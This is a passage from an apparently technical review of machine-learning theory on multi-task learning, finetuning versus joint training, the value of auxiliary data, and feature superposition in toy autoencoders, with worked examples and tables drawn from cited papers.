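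For joint training, the formula for the added penalty gives a dependence of −a/√(a² + β²). For finetuning in a diagonal network, Lippl and Lindsey derived a different penalty that follows the same law. The table gives both for β = 1, assuming the new head starts near zero.

| Strength a in the other task | Joint training: order | Joint training: dependence | Finetuning: order | Finetuning: dependence |
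|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | −0.71 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The middle of this range matters when the main task needs only a few of the auxiliary task's features. The network should then stay close to its existing features while using only a few of them, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. Joint training has a dependence between −0.2 and −0.8 only when a is between about 0.2 and 1.3. Finetuning has a dependence between those values when a is between about 0.005 and 0.6, where the upper limit is more than a hundred times the lower one.

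Shrinking all the weights after pretraining lowers a and moves the network down the table, which gives a practical way to influence finetuning. In the diagonal networks, joint training and ordinary finetuning benefited little when the main task used a small subset of the 40 auxiliary features, but finetuning did benefit after the researchers shrank the weights. ReLU networks benefited without any shrinking, but only with finetuning. Lippl and Lindsey report that they saw the ReLU result before deriving the penalty that explains it, so it is weaker evidence than their other tests.

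The conservation law is exact only when pretraining starts from weights near zero. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption for diagonal networks. If the initial weights are not negligible, or the new head starts away from zero, the penalty has a fixed scale, so doubling a and β no longer doubles it. They proved that the sum of order and dependence can then lie anywhere from 1 to 2. The conservation law, where the sum is 1, is the best case. At the other extreme, the order is 2 and the dependence is 0, and the network gets neither sparsity nor any benefit from pretraining. This happens when the initial weights are very large, because pretraining then changes them only slightly relative to their size.

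Within these limits, the best setting depends on how the tasks overlap. In calculations and simulations by Anguita and colleagues, strong dependence on the pretrained features worked best when both tasks used the same features, and a strong preference for sparsity worked best when they shared none. An intermediate setting worked best when the main task used a subset of the other task's features. Changing the relative size of the initial weights in the two layers shifts the network between these settings. Smaller weights in the first layer make finetuning more selective and less tied to the pretrained features.

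All these results assume that finetuning starts with a new head. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies finetuning that keeps the old head, which changes the penalty in two ways. First, the penalty depends on sign. To leading order, it is zero for a pretrained feature that keeps its sign, |β| for a new feature, and 2|β| for a pretrained feature whose sign is reversed. Second, the penalty does not favor sparsity among pretrained features that keep their signs, since none of them is penalized.

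In their theorem for noiseless labels, the number of examples needed is about s + f + m ln d, up to a constant factor. Here d is the number of inputs, s is the number the main task uses, m is the number of those that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f is the number of useless features it left behind. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, a network without pretraining has m = 100 and needs about 1,020 examples. If pretraining found 95 of the features and left no useless ones, the number drops to about 146. If it found the same 95 but left 900 useless features, the number rises to about 1,046, and the guarantee is no better than without pretraining.

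### Features that are similar but not identical

In a linear backbone where every input feeds every unit, two tasks can partly share features even when their target directions differ. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and cosine 0.9. One unit can point halfway between them and another along their difference. The two heads give the first unit weights of the same sign and the second unit weights of opposite signs. The total penalty is 3.39, compared with 4 for separate units. At cosine 0 the penalty is 4 either way, so this arrangement doesn't help when the signals are orthogonal.

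A ReLU backbone cannot do this. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary perpendicular to its input weights, and no mixture of the halfway and difference units reproduces a unit whose boundary lies elsewhere. To fit both tasks exactly on all inputs, the network needs two units, with a total weight penalty of 4 whether the cosine is 0.9 or 0. Lippl and Lindsey conclude that joint training cannot share such features "softly".

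Finetuning can, because it starts from the pretrained unit and only has to turn it. For ReLU networks, Lippl and Lindsey assume that finetuning finds the solution with the smallest squared change in the weights. If the new head starts at zero and the pretrained unit has strength 1, then a main-task feature of strength 1 at cosine ρ to that unit costs the smallest value of

1/u² + u² + 1 − 2uρ,

where u is the length of the unit's input weights after finetuning. The table compares this with the extra squared weight under joint training.

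| Cosine between the two features | Joint training | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 (with a new unit) |

The two columns measure different things, so their values are comparable only within a column. The weight penalty for joint training jumps as soon as the features differ, while the penalty for finetuning rises gradually. In finetuning, turning the old unit adds a smaller penalty than growing a new one as long as the cosine between the features is above about 0.47. Finetuning can turn the unit partly because nothing in it protects performance on the auxiliary task, which may suffer as a result.

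Lippl and Lindsey tested this with ReLU teachers whose features for the two tasks had cosine 0.9. Finetuning beat single-task training, but joint training did so only when the main task had few examples. With identical features and few examples, joint training beat finetuning, so the flexibility of finetuning hurts performance when the tasks don't require it.

Finetuning also lost its advantage at cosine 0.9 when the main task used its features much more weakly than the auxiliary task had. This is because, under the formula, turning a pretrained unit of strength 1 to fit a main-task feature of strength 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 0.20, about the same as growing a new unit. The penalty for an exactly aligned unit is only 0.01, and in the experiments finetuning still helped when the features had the same direction.

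Finetuning also does not always turn units as efficiently as the formula assumes. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports a toy setting in which finetuning all layers at the same learning rate distorted the pretrained features and lost the benefit of pretraining. Freezing those features avoids the distortion but prevents the network from learning new ones.

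Joint training doesn't always separate similar features when the network doesn't have to fit the data exactly. Shenouda and colleagues proved that if two units serve different tasks and their input weights are close enough, merging them lowers the loss plus weight decay. Merging two units of strength 1 reduces the weight penalty from 4 to 2.83, and the loss in fit shrinks to zero as the units get closer. How close they must be depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay. Merging may also partly explain why joint training helped at cosine 0.9 when examples were scarce, since a few examples cannot distinguish two directions that are nearly the same.

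### Sharing between unrelated tasks

The same penalty can make unrelated tasks share units. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) shows this for networks with a single input x. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the output at one value of x. Its penalty depends only on how much the slope changes there, and equals 2√(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) for changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ in two tasks.

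For example, let task 1 follow the rule y = 2 · max(0, x − 1.5), with training examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and labels 0, 0, 1 and 3. A network trained only on this task can fit the examples with one kink at 1.5, which is the true rule and has a penalty of 4. It can also connect the training points with straight lines, using kinks at 1 and 2, and this solution has the same penalty, 2 + 2 = 4.

Adding an unrelated task with labels 0, 0, 0 and −1 at the same inputs requires a kink at 2. If task 1 keeps its kink at 1.5, the total is 4 + 2 = 6. If task 1 joins the dots, both tasks can use the unit at 2, and the total is 2 + 2.83 = 4.83. Joint training with weight decay therefore favours joining the dots, and the network now predicts 0.5 for task 1 at x = 1.5, where the right answer is 0. The network had more than enough capacity for both rules. The second task only broke the tie between task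 1's two solutions, in favour of the wrong one.

Nakhleh and colleagues studied single-input networks that fit their data exactly with the smallest weights. They proved that with two or more tasks, the solution is almost always unique and connects neighboring data points with straight lines in every task. It needs at most one unit fewer than there are data points, and every unit serves all the tasks. They note that this solution can be preferable because the function stays close to the training data, but whether it helps depends on the true rule behind the data.

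For several inputs, their result is approximate and requires many tasks. Each task then approximately solves a squared-penalty regression on a fixed set of features. The β²/a limit gives some intuition for this. When many tasks use a unit, their combined strength takes the place of a, and no single task has much influence on which features the backbone keeps.

### Tests in deeper networks

Lippl and Lindsey also tested their ideas on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The main task was to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, and the auxiliary task was to classify the other 98. With ResNet-18, a convolutional network, joint training and finetuning both improved on training for the main task alone. With a seven-layer vision transformer, finetuning helped but joint training gave no similar benefit.

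The transformer architecture may not explain the difference, because the researchers also trained the two networks differently. They trained the ResNet by gradient descent with momentum. For the transformer they used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, with a small weight decay. The theory also does not predict which of the two networks joint training should help, since nobody knows how similar the features needed for the two tasks are.

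Shrinking the weights before finetuning improved the ResNet. Finetuning then also reduced the number of dimensions that the network's activations occupied, and nearly all the remaining dimensions came from pretraining, as nested feature selection would predict. Halving the weights also improved finetuning in each of Lippl and Lindsey's tests with convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The vision transformer did worse with either smaller or larger weights. They suggest that it was already in the right range, which is possible, but their theory of shallow networks can't predict where that range lies.

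Anguita and colleagues used the same design, with fifty random choices of the two classes. Finetuning improved when they made the initial weights smaller in the first three of ResNet-18's four stages. It also improved when they switched to Adam, when they pretrained on 60 classes instead of 98, and when the finetuning images were photographs of house numbers. The ranking of the individual scales was not always consistent, though those differences were not statistically significant. Reducing the initial embedding weights also generally helped in small Transformers that learned modular arithmetic. These networks had more trouble with new moduli that shared no prime factor with the old ones, where one would expect the fewest features to carry over.

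Both sets of experiments mostly concern finetuning. A more direct test for joint training is to vary the weight decay and see whether the tasks share more features. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) comes close to this test by training Transformers with a shared backbone on two or three arithmetic tasks. The cosines between gradients from different tasks were low at a weight decay of 0.1 and 0.24–0.38 at 1.0. But the cosines between gradients from the same task also rose, from 0.14–0.49 to 0.77–0.84. Strong weight decay seems to have made all the gradients more consistent, so the result is weak evidence that the tasks shared more features.

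The group lasso describes the solution with the smallest weights, which training doesn't necessarily find. According to Lippl and Lindsey, gradient descent from tiny initial weights finds the equivalent solution in two-layer diagonal networks with one output, even without weight decay, but not in deeper ones. For networks with several outputs, and for all ReLU networks, they treat the explicit penalty as a stand-in for the effect of training.

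Some evidence suggests that the stand-in is reasonable. When the main task had few examples, their jointly trained diagonal networks found solutions with a lower group-lasso penalty than the true rule, as one would expect if training were minimising it. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* that gradient descent without any explicit penalty favours group-sparse solutions in a linear network with a special arrangement of weights. However, their groups are sets of inputs in a single regression, not one feature's strengths across several tasks.

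## Pooled data and the quality of a shared feature

Weight decay can lead tasks to share a feature, but sharing improves a task's predictions only if the shared feature is more accurate than the one the task would have learned alone. In the one-activation example, the shared feature was never more accurate, because the labels were noise-free and the data unlimited. With noisy labels and few examples, a second task that needs the same feature supplies more evidence about it. Suppose each task alone would estimate one of the feature's weights with error variance 1. If the two errors are independent, their average has variance ½. If the errors have correlation c, the variance is (1 + c)/2, so a second task whose labels contain exactly the same noise leaves the variance at 1.

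Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, calculate the gain from training two linear tasks together on a backbone with a single activation, which they must share. The main task has n examples, d inputs and label noise of variance σ². When the main task is trained alone, its expected error exceeds σ² by about σ²d/(n − d). If an auxiliary task has the same rule and the same distribution of inputs, adding m of its examples lowers this excess error to σ²d/(n + m − d). With d = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.25, the excess error is 0.125 alone and 0.05 with 300 auxiliary examples.

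### Pooling two different rules

If the two rules differ, the single activation computes a compromise between them. The auxiliary examples still average out noise, but they also pull the main task's predictions towards the wrong rule. Let D² be the squared distance between the two target directions, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance 1. When the rules differ by little compared with what they have in common, the excess error becomes

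σ²d/(n + m − d) + D² × [m²(n + m − d) + dnm] / [(n + m)²(n + m − d)].

If both datasets are large compared with d, the factor multiplying D² is close to (m/(n + m))², the square of the auxiliary task's share of the data. The table gives the excess error for the same main task as before, with d = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.25.

| Auxiliary examples | D² = 0.08 | D² = 0.18 | D² = 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
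| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.134 |
| 200 | 0.080 | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| 600 | 0.069 | 0.116 | 0.223 |
| 3,000 | 0.074 | 0.157 | 0.344 |

Auxiliary data always help in the left column and always hurt in the right column. In the middle column they help up to about 840 examples and help most near 200.

Yang and colleagues derive the boundaries between these cases. With unlimited auxiliary data the network would learn the auxiliary rule exactly, and D² is the error of that rule on the main task. Any amount of auxiliary data helps if D² is at most σ²d/(n − d), the main task's excess error when trained alone, which is 0.125 here. No amount helps if D² is at least σ²n/(n − d), or 0.375. An auxiliary label is in effect a main-task label with extra noise of variance D², and beyond this second boundary even the first such label increases the main task's error.

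The middle case suggests adding auxiliary data in stages and stopping when performance on the main task drops. Yang and colleagues tried this on 15 cases from six text-classification datasets. It used 65% less computation than ordinary training and did not lower accuracy. Zhang, Fu and colleagues likewise argue that using every available auxiliary example can be suboptimal, and give a framework for calculating how many to use in *A High-Dimensional Statistical Method for Optimizing Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2025).

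### Averaging noise during training

These formulas describe a network that has reached the exact minimum for a fixed dataset. Milanesio and colleagues instead study a network that trains on a fresh example at every step, so it cannot overfit. But each noisy label pushes the weights slightly away from their correct values, and the weights keep fluctuating for as long as training continues. For one linear task, the resulting error is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the label noise.

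The labels for both tasks come from one "teacher" network, and the trained network has the same number of hidden units as the teacher. The tasks therefore need exactly the same hidden features, and they differ only in how their heads combine them. Recall that, for linear units, an auxiliary task with weight β whose head has cosine ρ with the main head multiplies the main task's error by

1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β).

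| Auxiliary weight β | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.41 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

The case ρ = 1 shows where the formula comes from. The two tasks have the same correct outputs, so their gradients add. The sum acts like a single task whose learning rate is 1 + β times as large and whose label noise has (1 + β²)/(1 + β)² times the variance. The error is proportional to the product of these two factors, (1 + β²)/(1 + β). At β = 1, the noise variance halves but the learning rate doubles, so the error is unchanged. The error is smallest at β = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, where the noise variance falls by 41%, the learning rate rises by 41%, and the error falls by 17%.

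At smaller ρ, the main head picks up only part of each auxiliary update, and both the gain and the harm shrink in proportion to ρ². The largest gain at ρ = 0.5 is therefore about 4%. The best β is 0.41 for every nonzero ρ.

Part of this result depends on how the weights enter the loss. If the main task has weight 1 − β instead of 1, equal weights of ½ halve the main task's error at every ρ. At ρ = 1 the improvement comes entirely from averaging noise, because the combined learning rate is unchanged. At ρ = 0 it comes entirely from halving the main task's learning rate, which a single-task network could also do. An experiment that sets the weights this way could therefore show a large gain even when the auxiliary task contributes no information.

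Similarity between the heads also moves error from the main task to the auxiliary task. In this model, the main task's error plus β times the auxiliary task's error always equals 1 + β², in units of the main task's error when trained alone. At β = 0.41, the total is 1.17. With orthogonal heads, the main task's error is 1 and the auxiliary task's is 0.41, while with identical heads both are 0.83. The auxiliary task has little noise of its own because its small weight gives it a small learning rate, but when the heads are similar it also receives noise from the main task's gradients.

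The results above assume that the two tasks' labels are equally noisy. If the standard deviation of the auxiliary noise is δ times that of the main task, the best auxiliary weight β is √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1. An auxiliary task with half the noise should have a weight of 1.24, which cuts the main task's error by up to 38%. One with twice the noise should have a weight of 0.12, which cuts the error by at most 6%. A weight above 1 is harmful for equally noisy tasks but can be best when the auxiliary labels are cleaner.

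Two auxiliary tasks give twice the gain of one if their heads are orthogonal and both have the same ρ with the main task. But two orthogonal heads can't both have a cosine above 0.71 with the main task's head, so the largest possible gain in this arrangement is again 17%.

**Nonlinear units.** Milanesio and colleagues repeated the analysis for ReLU units and for units with an S-shaped response. At β = 1 the main task's error still equals its single-task error, and the weighted total is still the same for every ρ. With S-shaped units, the best β was below 0.41 for every pair of heads they sampled, but this was not true of every pair with ReLU units. More importantly, the error no longer depends on ρ alone.

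For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units with orthogonal input weights, a main head of (1, 1) and an auxiliary head of (1, −1). The heads are orthogonal, so with linear units the auxiliary task would have no effect. With ReLU units, the equations in the paper give a main-task error 13% lower at β = 0.4, compared with 17% lower for identical heads. The auxiliary task helps because each ReLU unit is off for half the inputs. When exactly one unit is active, the two tasks' outputs are equal up to sign, so both labels give information about that unit's weights.

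The theory also assumes independent Gaussian inputs, heads of equal length, many more inputs than hidden units and a small learning rate. Its predictions matched numerical solutions for learning rates up to about 0.01 and became less accurate as the rate approached 1. A more important limitation in practice is that the network could learn the main task perfectly without help, given a small enough learning rate. The formula therefore describes how precisely a network settles on the right features and doesn't cover how it discovers features from scarce data.

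One of their experiments does bear on whether training discovers the right features. They trained networks with S-shaped units from 30 random initialisations for each of 30 random teachers. With an auxiliary task at β = 0.41, 825 of the 900 runs reached the error that the theory predicts. Without it, only 457 did, and the rest never found the correct features. Milanesio and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but the difference is much larger than any gain in the linear formula, so the auxiliary task's greater benefit may be helping the network find the right features at all.

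### Inputs that vary in different directions

Two tasks can have nearly the same target direction and still provide evidence about different parts of it. Wu and colleagues showed this with two auxiliary tasks that had the same target direction, only one of which helped the main task at every sample size. Each task had 100 inputs, ten of which had a standard deviation 100 times that of the others. The helpful auxiliary task had the same ten high-variance inputs as the main task, while the harmful one had ten different ones. The harmful task's examples hardly varied along the inputs that mattered most to the main task, so determining the weights on those inputs took many more examples.

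The improvement in this experiment probably reflects unfinished training. Gradient descent is very slow along input directions with little variation, and more data from a similar task can speed it up. Noise averaging cannot explain the improvement, because the labels had no noise and the main task had 9,000 examples for 100 weights, so an exact least-squares fit would have recovered its rule perfectly.

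Yang and colleagues, who include the three authors of the earlier paper, separated the effect of the inputs from the effect of the rules. They gave both tasks the same rule and changed only the input covariances. Suppose there are two input directions, and the auxiliary inputs have four times the main task's variance along one and a quarter of it along the other. When both datasets are large, the main task's excess error is proportional to the sum over directions of 1/(n + ms), where s is the ratio of the two variances. With n = 300, the excess error as a fraction of its value without auxiliary data is:

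| Auxiliary examples | Same covariance | Different covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Surprisingly, mismatched data are better than matched data when there are few examples. One hundred mismatched examples supply as much evidence as 400 matched ones along the first direction, which more than makes up for the loss along the second. With 900 mismatched examples, the second direction still receives only 225 examples' worth of evidence and accounts for most of the remaining error. Yang and colleagues proved that the advantage always switches to matched data at m = n if the variance ratios come in reciprocal pairs, such as 4 and ¼.

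Every value in both columns is below 1, so when the rules are identical, a covariance mismatch never makes auxiliary data worse than none. Negative transfer at the minimum of the joint loss also requires the rules to differ, though a difference as small as a cosine of 0.96 can be enough. For models with more inputs than examples, *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) identifies "free-lunch" mismatches, in which data with a different covariance bring the benefits of transfer with limited drawbacks.

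Wu and colleagues also proved that enough auxiliary data guarantee a good result on the main task if the two tasks' rules are close. How close they must be depends on the main task's condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread of its inputs over all directions. Let c be the condition number times the sine of the angle between the two target directions. If c is at most ⅓ and the auxiliary task has enough examples, the error in the main task's learned rule, relative to the length of the true rule, is at most 6c plus a term for label noise. The number of examples required rises steeply as either task's inputs become less evenly spread across directions.

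The condition shows why the geometry of the inputs matters, but the bound is loose. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a sine of 0.28, so 6c is 1.68 even if the inputs vary equally in all directions. That exceeds the relative error of 1 from always predicting zero. 6c falls to 0.1 only if the two directions are within one degree of each other. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the condition number was about 100, so c was about 28 and the theorem does not apply.

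To correct mismatched inputs, Wu and colleagues proposed covariance alignment, which gives each task its own matrix between its input embeddings and the shared backbone. Training adjusts these matrices along with the heads, so each task can rotate and rescale its inputs before they reach the shared weights. In the synthetic example, the method removed the negative transfer when the auxiliary task had few examples and matched ordinary joint training when it had many. On sentence-classification tasks with an LSTM, it improved accuracy for 13 of 15 task pairs, by up to 4.1%, and the tasks' covariances became more similar in all 15.

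Their best-known result, from 2020, used five tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Adding the alignment matrices to the language model BERT-Large raised the average score by 2.35%, and the method did better on 7 of 10 task pairs. However, the researchers froze BERT's weights and trained a separate matrix and head for each task, so one task's examples could not affect another's predictions. The gain shows that a private layer improves a frozen model, but it is not evidence of better transfer.

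The same concern applies to the linear model. Task t's overall rule is the product of its matrix, the shared weights and its head. An unconstrained matrix can turn the shared direction into any other direction, so every task can reach its single-task solution even when the backbone has only one activation. Alignment can therefore prevent harm by ending the sharing. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that alignment corrects a mismatch. They fixed the main task at 1,000 examples and varied the auxiliary task from 100 to 3,000. The gain from alignment grew with the amount of auxiliary data, as the theory predicts, because a mismatch does the most harm when the auxiliary dataset is larger than the main one.

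### When auxiliary data help

Wu and colleagues' bound limits how far the learned rule can be from the true one, but it doesn't show whether training on the main task alone would have done better. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* and give a necessary and sufficient condition for the auxiliary task to help in linear regression. In their setting, all tasks share the same N Gaussian inputs of dimension d and one set of model weights, but have different labels. The main task has weight 1 in the loss and the auxiliary task has weight λ. The fitted rule is then a weighted average of the two rules the tasks would learn separately.

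Two quantities decide the outcome. Eₘ is the main task's excess error when trained alone, which equals its noise variance times d/(N − d − 1). Eₐ is the excess error that the auxiliary task's own fitted rule would have on the main task. It equals the auxiliary noise variance times the same factor, plus D², which is now the variance of the difference between the two tasks' noise-free labels. For one auxiliary task, the joint excess error is

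(Eₘ + λ²Eₐ)/(1 + λ)²,

and the auxiliary task helps if and only if

λ(Eₐ − Eₘ) < 2Eₘ.

If Eₐ is no larger than Eₘ, the auxiliary task helps at every positive weight. Otherwise, it helps only at positive weights below 2Eₘ/(Eₐ − Eₘ). The best weight is Eₘ/Eₐ, which reduces the excess error by the fraction Eₘ/(Eₘ + Eₐ).

One of Liu and colleagues' simulations had 100 examples, 80 inputs, and label noise with a standard deviation of 10 for the main task and 1 for the auxiliary task. The rules were far apart, with D² of about 2,000. Eₘ is about 421 and Eₐ about 2,004, so the best weight is 0.21 and any weight above 0.53 does harm. At the best weight, the excess error falls by 17%. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, Eₘ would drop to about 9, the best weight to 0.004, and the gain to about 0.4%. Auxiliary data are useful mainly when the main task is short of examples, because extra examples shrink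 the main task's noise error but don't change the difference between the rules.

For two identical tasks with equally noisy labels, Liu and colleagues' analysis gives a best weight of 1 and a gain of 50%, whereas Milanesio and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.41 and a gain of 17%. The results are compatible because Liu and colleagues solve for the exact minimum on a fixed dataset, where there is no learning rate for the auxiliary gradient to increase. Real training usually has both kinds of error, so neither weight is a general recommendation.

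The condition also implies that some positive weight always helps, however different the auxiliary task is, but this benefit can come from shrinkage alone. If the auxiliary labels are all zero, the joint fit is the main task's own rule shrunk towards zero, and a little shrinkage lowers the expected error of an unregularised least-squares fit. This auxiliary task contains no information, yet it meets the condition at small weights. A fairer baseline would be a single-task model with ordinary weight decay. Yang and colleagues made this comparison in simulations with 50 inputs and 100 examples per task, and joint training still had the lowest error.

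With several auxiliary tasks, Liu and colleagues first choose the proportions among them and then their total weight. The proportions depend on how close the weighted average of the auxiliary rules is to the main rule, so testing auxiliary tasks one at a time can miss tasks that help much more in combination. For example, suppose the main rule is (1, 0), the auxiliary rules are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each task's noise alone would cause an excess error of 0.1. Either auxiliary task by itself reduces the main task's excess error by at most 22%. In equal proportions, their differences from the main rule cancel, and together they can reduce the error by 67%.

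In practice the noise levels and true rules are unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the training data. They prove that the resulting weights approach the best ones as the data grow. Wu and colleagues had earlier used a rougher method for tasks with the same inputs, giving more weight to tasks whose labels depend on the input directions that the group as a whole uses most. On 14 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays, this method improved the average AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by 0.4% compared with equal weights. When the researchers randomised 20% of one task's labels, the average improvement across ten task pairs was 1.0%.

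Liu and colleagues' exact condition no longer holds once each task has its own head. For a linear backbone with fewer activations than tasks, they prove only an upper limit on the main task's error. If this limit is below the single-task error, a benefit is guaranteed, but this condition is sufficient rather than exact. The limit is low when a few directions capture most of the tasks' combined signal and the gap between those directions and the rest is large compared with the label noise. They show that the limit can fall below the single-task error, but they use an auxiliary task with almost the same rule as the main task and a tenth of its label noise, which is about as favourable as auxiliary data can be.

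## Overlapping features in one activation space

Tasks that need different features can still affect each other, because a backbone with few activations has to store those features along overlapping directions. A simple example is an autoencoder that compresses a list of d feature values into m activations, where m is smaller than d, and is trained to reproduce the list from them. Reproducing each feature is a separate task, and all d tasks share the same m activations.

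In the standard version, each feature i has one vector wᵢ with m entries. The network uses wᵢ to write the feature into the activations and uses it again as the head that reads the feature back out. The reconstruction of feature i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features j and bᵢ is a constant, the bias. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, the same leak between overlapping directions as before, and a network that represents more than m features always has some.

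### Two features in one dimension

Suppose each of two features is either present (1) or absent (0), and the network has one activation, so the weights w₁ and w₂ are single numbers. If the features always occur together, setting both weights to 1/√2 reproduces them exactly. Output 1 is then ½f₁ + ½f₂, so each feature supplies half of the other's reconstruction. This interference is constructive, and removing it would halve both outputs.

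If the features rarely occur together, equal weights work badly, because either feature alone produces ½ in both outputs. Weights of 1 and −1 do better. When only feature 1 is present, output 1 is 1, and output 2 receives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The outputs are wrong only when both features are present, because the features then cancel and both outputs are 0.

The table gives the expected squared error, summed over the two outputs, when each feature is present in 5% of inputs. In the last row, the network ignores feature 2 and always outputs that feature's average value.

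| Weights | Features always together | Features independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√2 and 1/√2 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 1 and −1, with a ReLU | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

For independent features, equal weights are no better than dropping one feature. For partly correlated features that are equally common, in a model with no bias term, equal weights beat opposite weights when feature 2 is present in more than a third of the inputs that contain feature 1.

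### Interference as noise

Elhage and colleagues introduced this ReLU autoencoder in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and for several years their account shaped how researchers thought about interference. They mostly studied features that are sparse (rarely present) and uncorrelated. Interference between such features is noise, because a leak from one gives no information about whether another is present. The best a network can do is keep the overlaps small or negative and use the ReLU to remove as much interference as possible. The resulting feature directions form regular shapes. For example, three features in two dimensions form a triangle in which every pair has cosine −½, so a feature that is active alone sends only negative leaks to the other two.

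With five features in two dimensions, some interference is positive, and a ReLU alone cannot remove it. In a regular pentagon, each vector has cosine 0.31 with each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference but would also cut the signal from 1 to 0.69. To restore the signal, the network can lengthen the vectors until ‖wᵢ‖² is 1.45 and set the bias to −0.45. Removing the interference this way therefore requires larger weights, and it fails when several features are present at once.

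Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, write this quantity as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum now includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, each corner of the triangle scores ⅔, and each of two opposite features scores ½. But two perfectly correlated features with equal weights also score ½. Squaring the overlaps removes their sign, so the measure shows that two features share a dimension and gives no information about whether the sharing helps.

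### Interference that carries the signal

Features in real data are often correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this correlation can make interference useful, for example when two features always occur together.

Their argument starts from an autoencoder without the ReLU, on features with mean zero. Let P be the table of overlaps, so that Pᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ and the output is f̂ = Pf. A classical result says that the best such P projects the input onto its top m principal components, the m directions along which the features vary most. If all the variation lies in those directions, projecting the input leaves it unchanged and f̂ᵢ = fᵢ. The signal term contributes Pᵢᵢfᵢ, so the interference must contribute the rest:

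interference = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ.

It is a fixed fraction of the feature's own value, so it always pushes the output the right way.

Twelve features, one for each month, might have values that always follow a circle, with month k taking the value cos(θ − 30°k), where θ is the time of year expressed as an angle. The twelve values depend on only two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so two activations are enough to represent them. The best P has entries Pᵢⱼ = cos(30°(i − j))/6. Each month supplies one sixth of its own output, and the other eleven together supply five sixths. July's overlap with January is −1/6, but July's value is always the negative of January's, so July adds one sixth of January's value to January's output.

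In real data, some variation lies outside the top m components. The interference is then (1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ minus an error εᵢ, and the average total squared error equals the variance outside those components. The more of the variation the top m components capture, the closer the interference comes to (1 − Pᵢᵢ)fᵢ.

One could object that this is hardly superposition, because if twelve features depend on only two numbers, the network is storing two quantities in two dimensions. Prieto and colleagues accept the connection to principal component analysis, which they describe as a form of superposition. They call a feature linearly superposed if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it, and non-linearly superposed if recovery needs something like a ReLU. It is more informative to ask whether networks that have a ReLU, and could filter interference, use constructive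 interference anyway.

Constructive interference needs smaller weights than filtering does, so weight decay favours it, much as the group-lasso penalty favours one shared feature over several private ones. The squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖² are the diagonal entries of P, and the diagonal of a projection onto m dimensions always adds up to m. In the circular example, the total is 12 × 1/6 = 2. A network that filters interference needs ‖wᵢ‖² near 1 for every feature, because the other features don't contribute to the signal, so its total is about d, or 12 here. The difference in total is largest when the bottleneck dimension m is much smaller than d.

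This comparison matters only if the two solutions fit about equally well. When features are sparse and nearly independent, a projection onto m components loses most of the data, and filtering is better despite its larger weights. Prieto and colleagues do not derive exactly when one solution becomes better than the other.

### Twelve months at different widths

Prieto and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data with twelve features, one for each month. For each example, they drew a time of year and then switched each feature on or off at random, with a higher probability for months near that time. With the settings they list, when one month is present, a neighbouring month is also present about 70% of the time and the opposite month about 1.5% of the time.

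They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU at widths from 2 to 12. The linear ones always learned the principal components, which place the months in a circle. The ReLU autoencoders did three different things:

| Activations | What the ReLU autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | the circle, much as in the linear autoencoder |
| 6 to 10 | pairs of opposite vectors, with the ReLU removing negative leaks |
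| 12 | one dimension per month, with no overlap |

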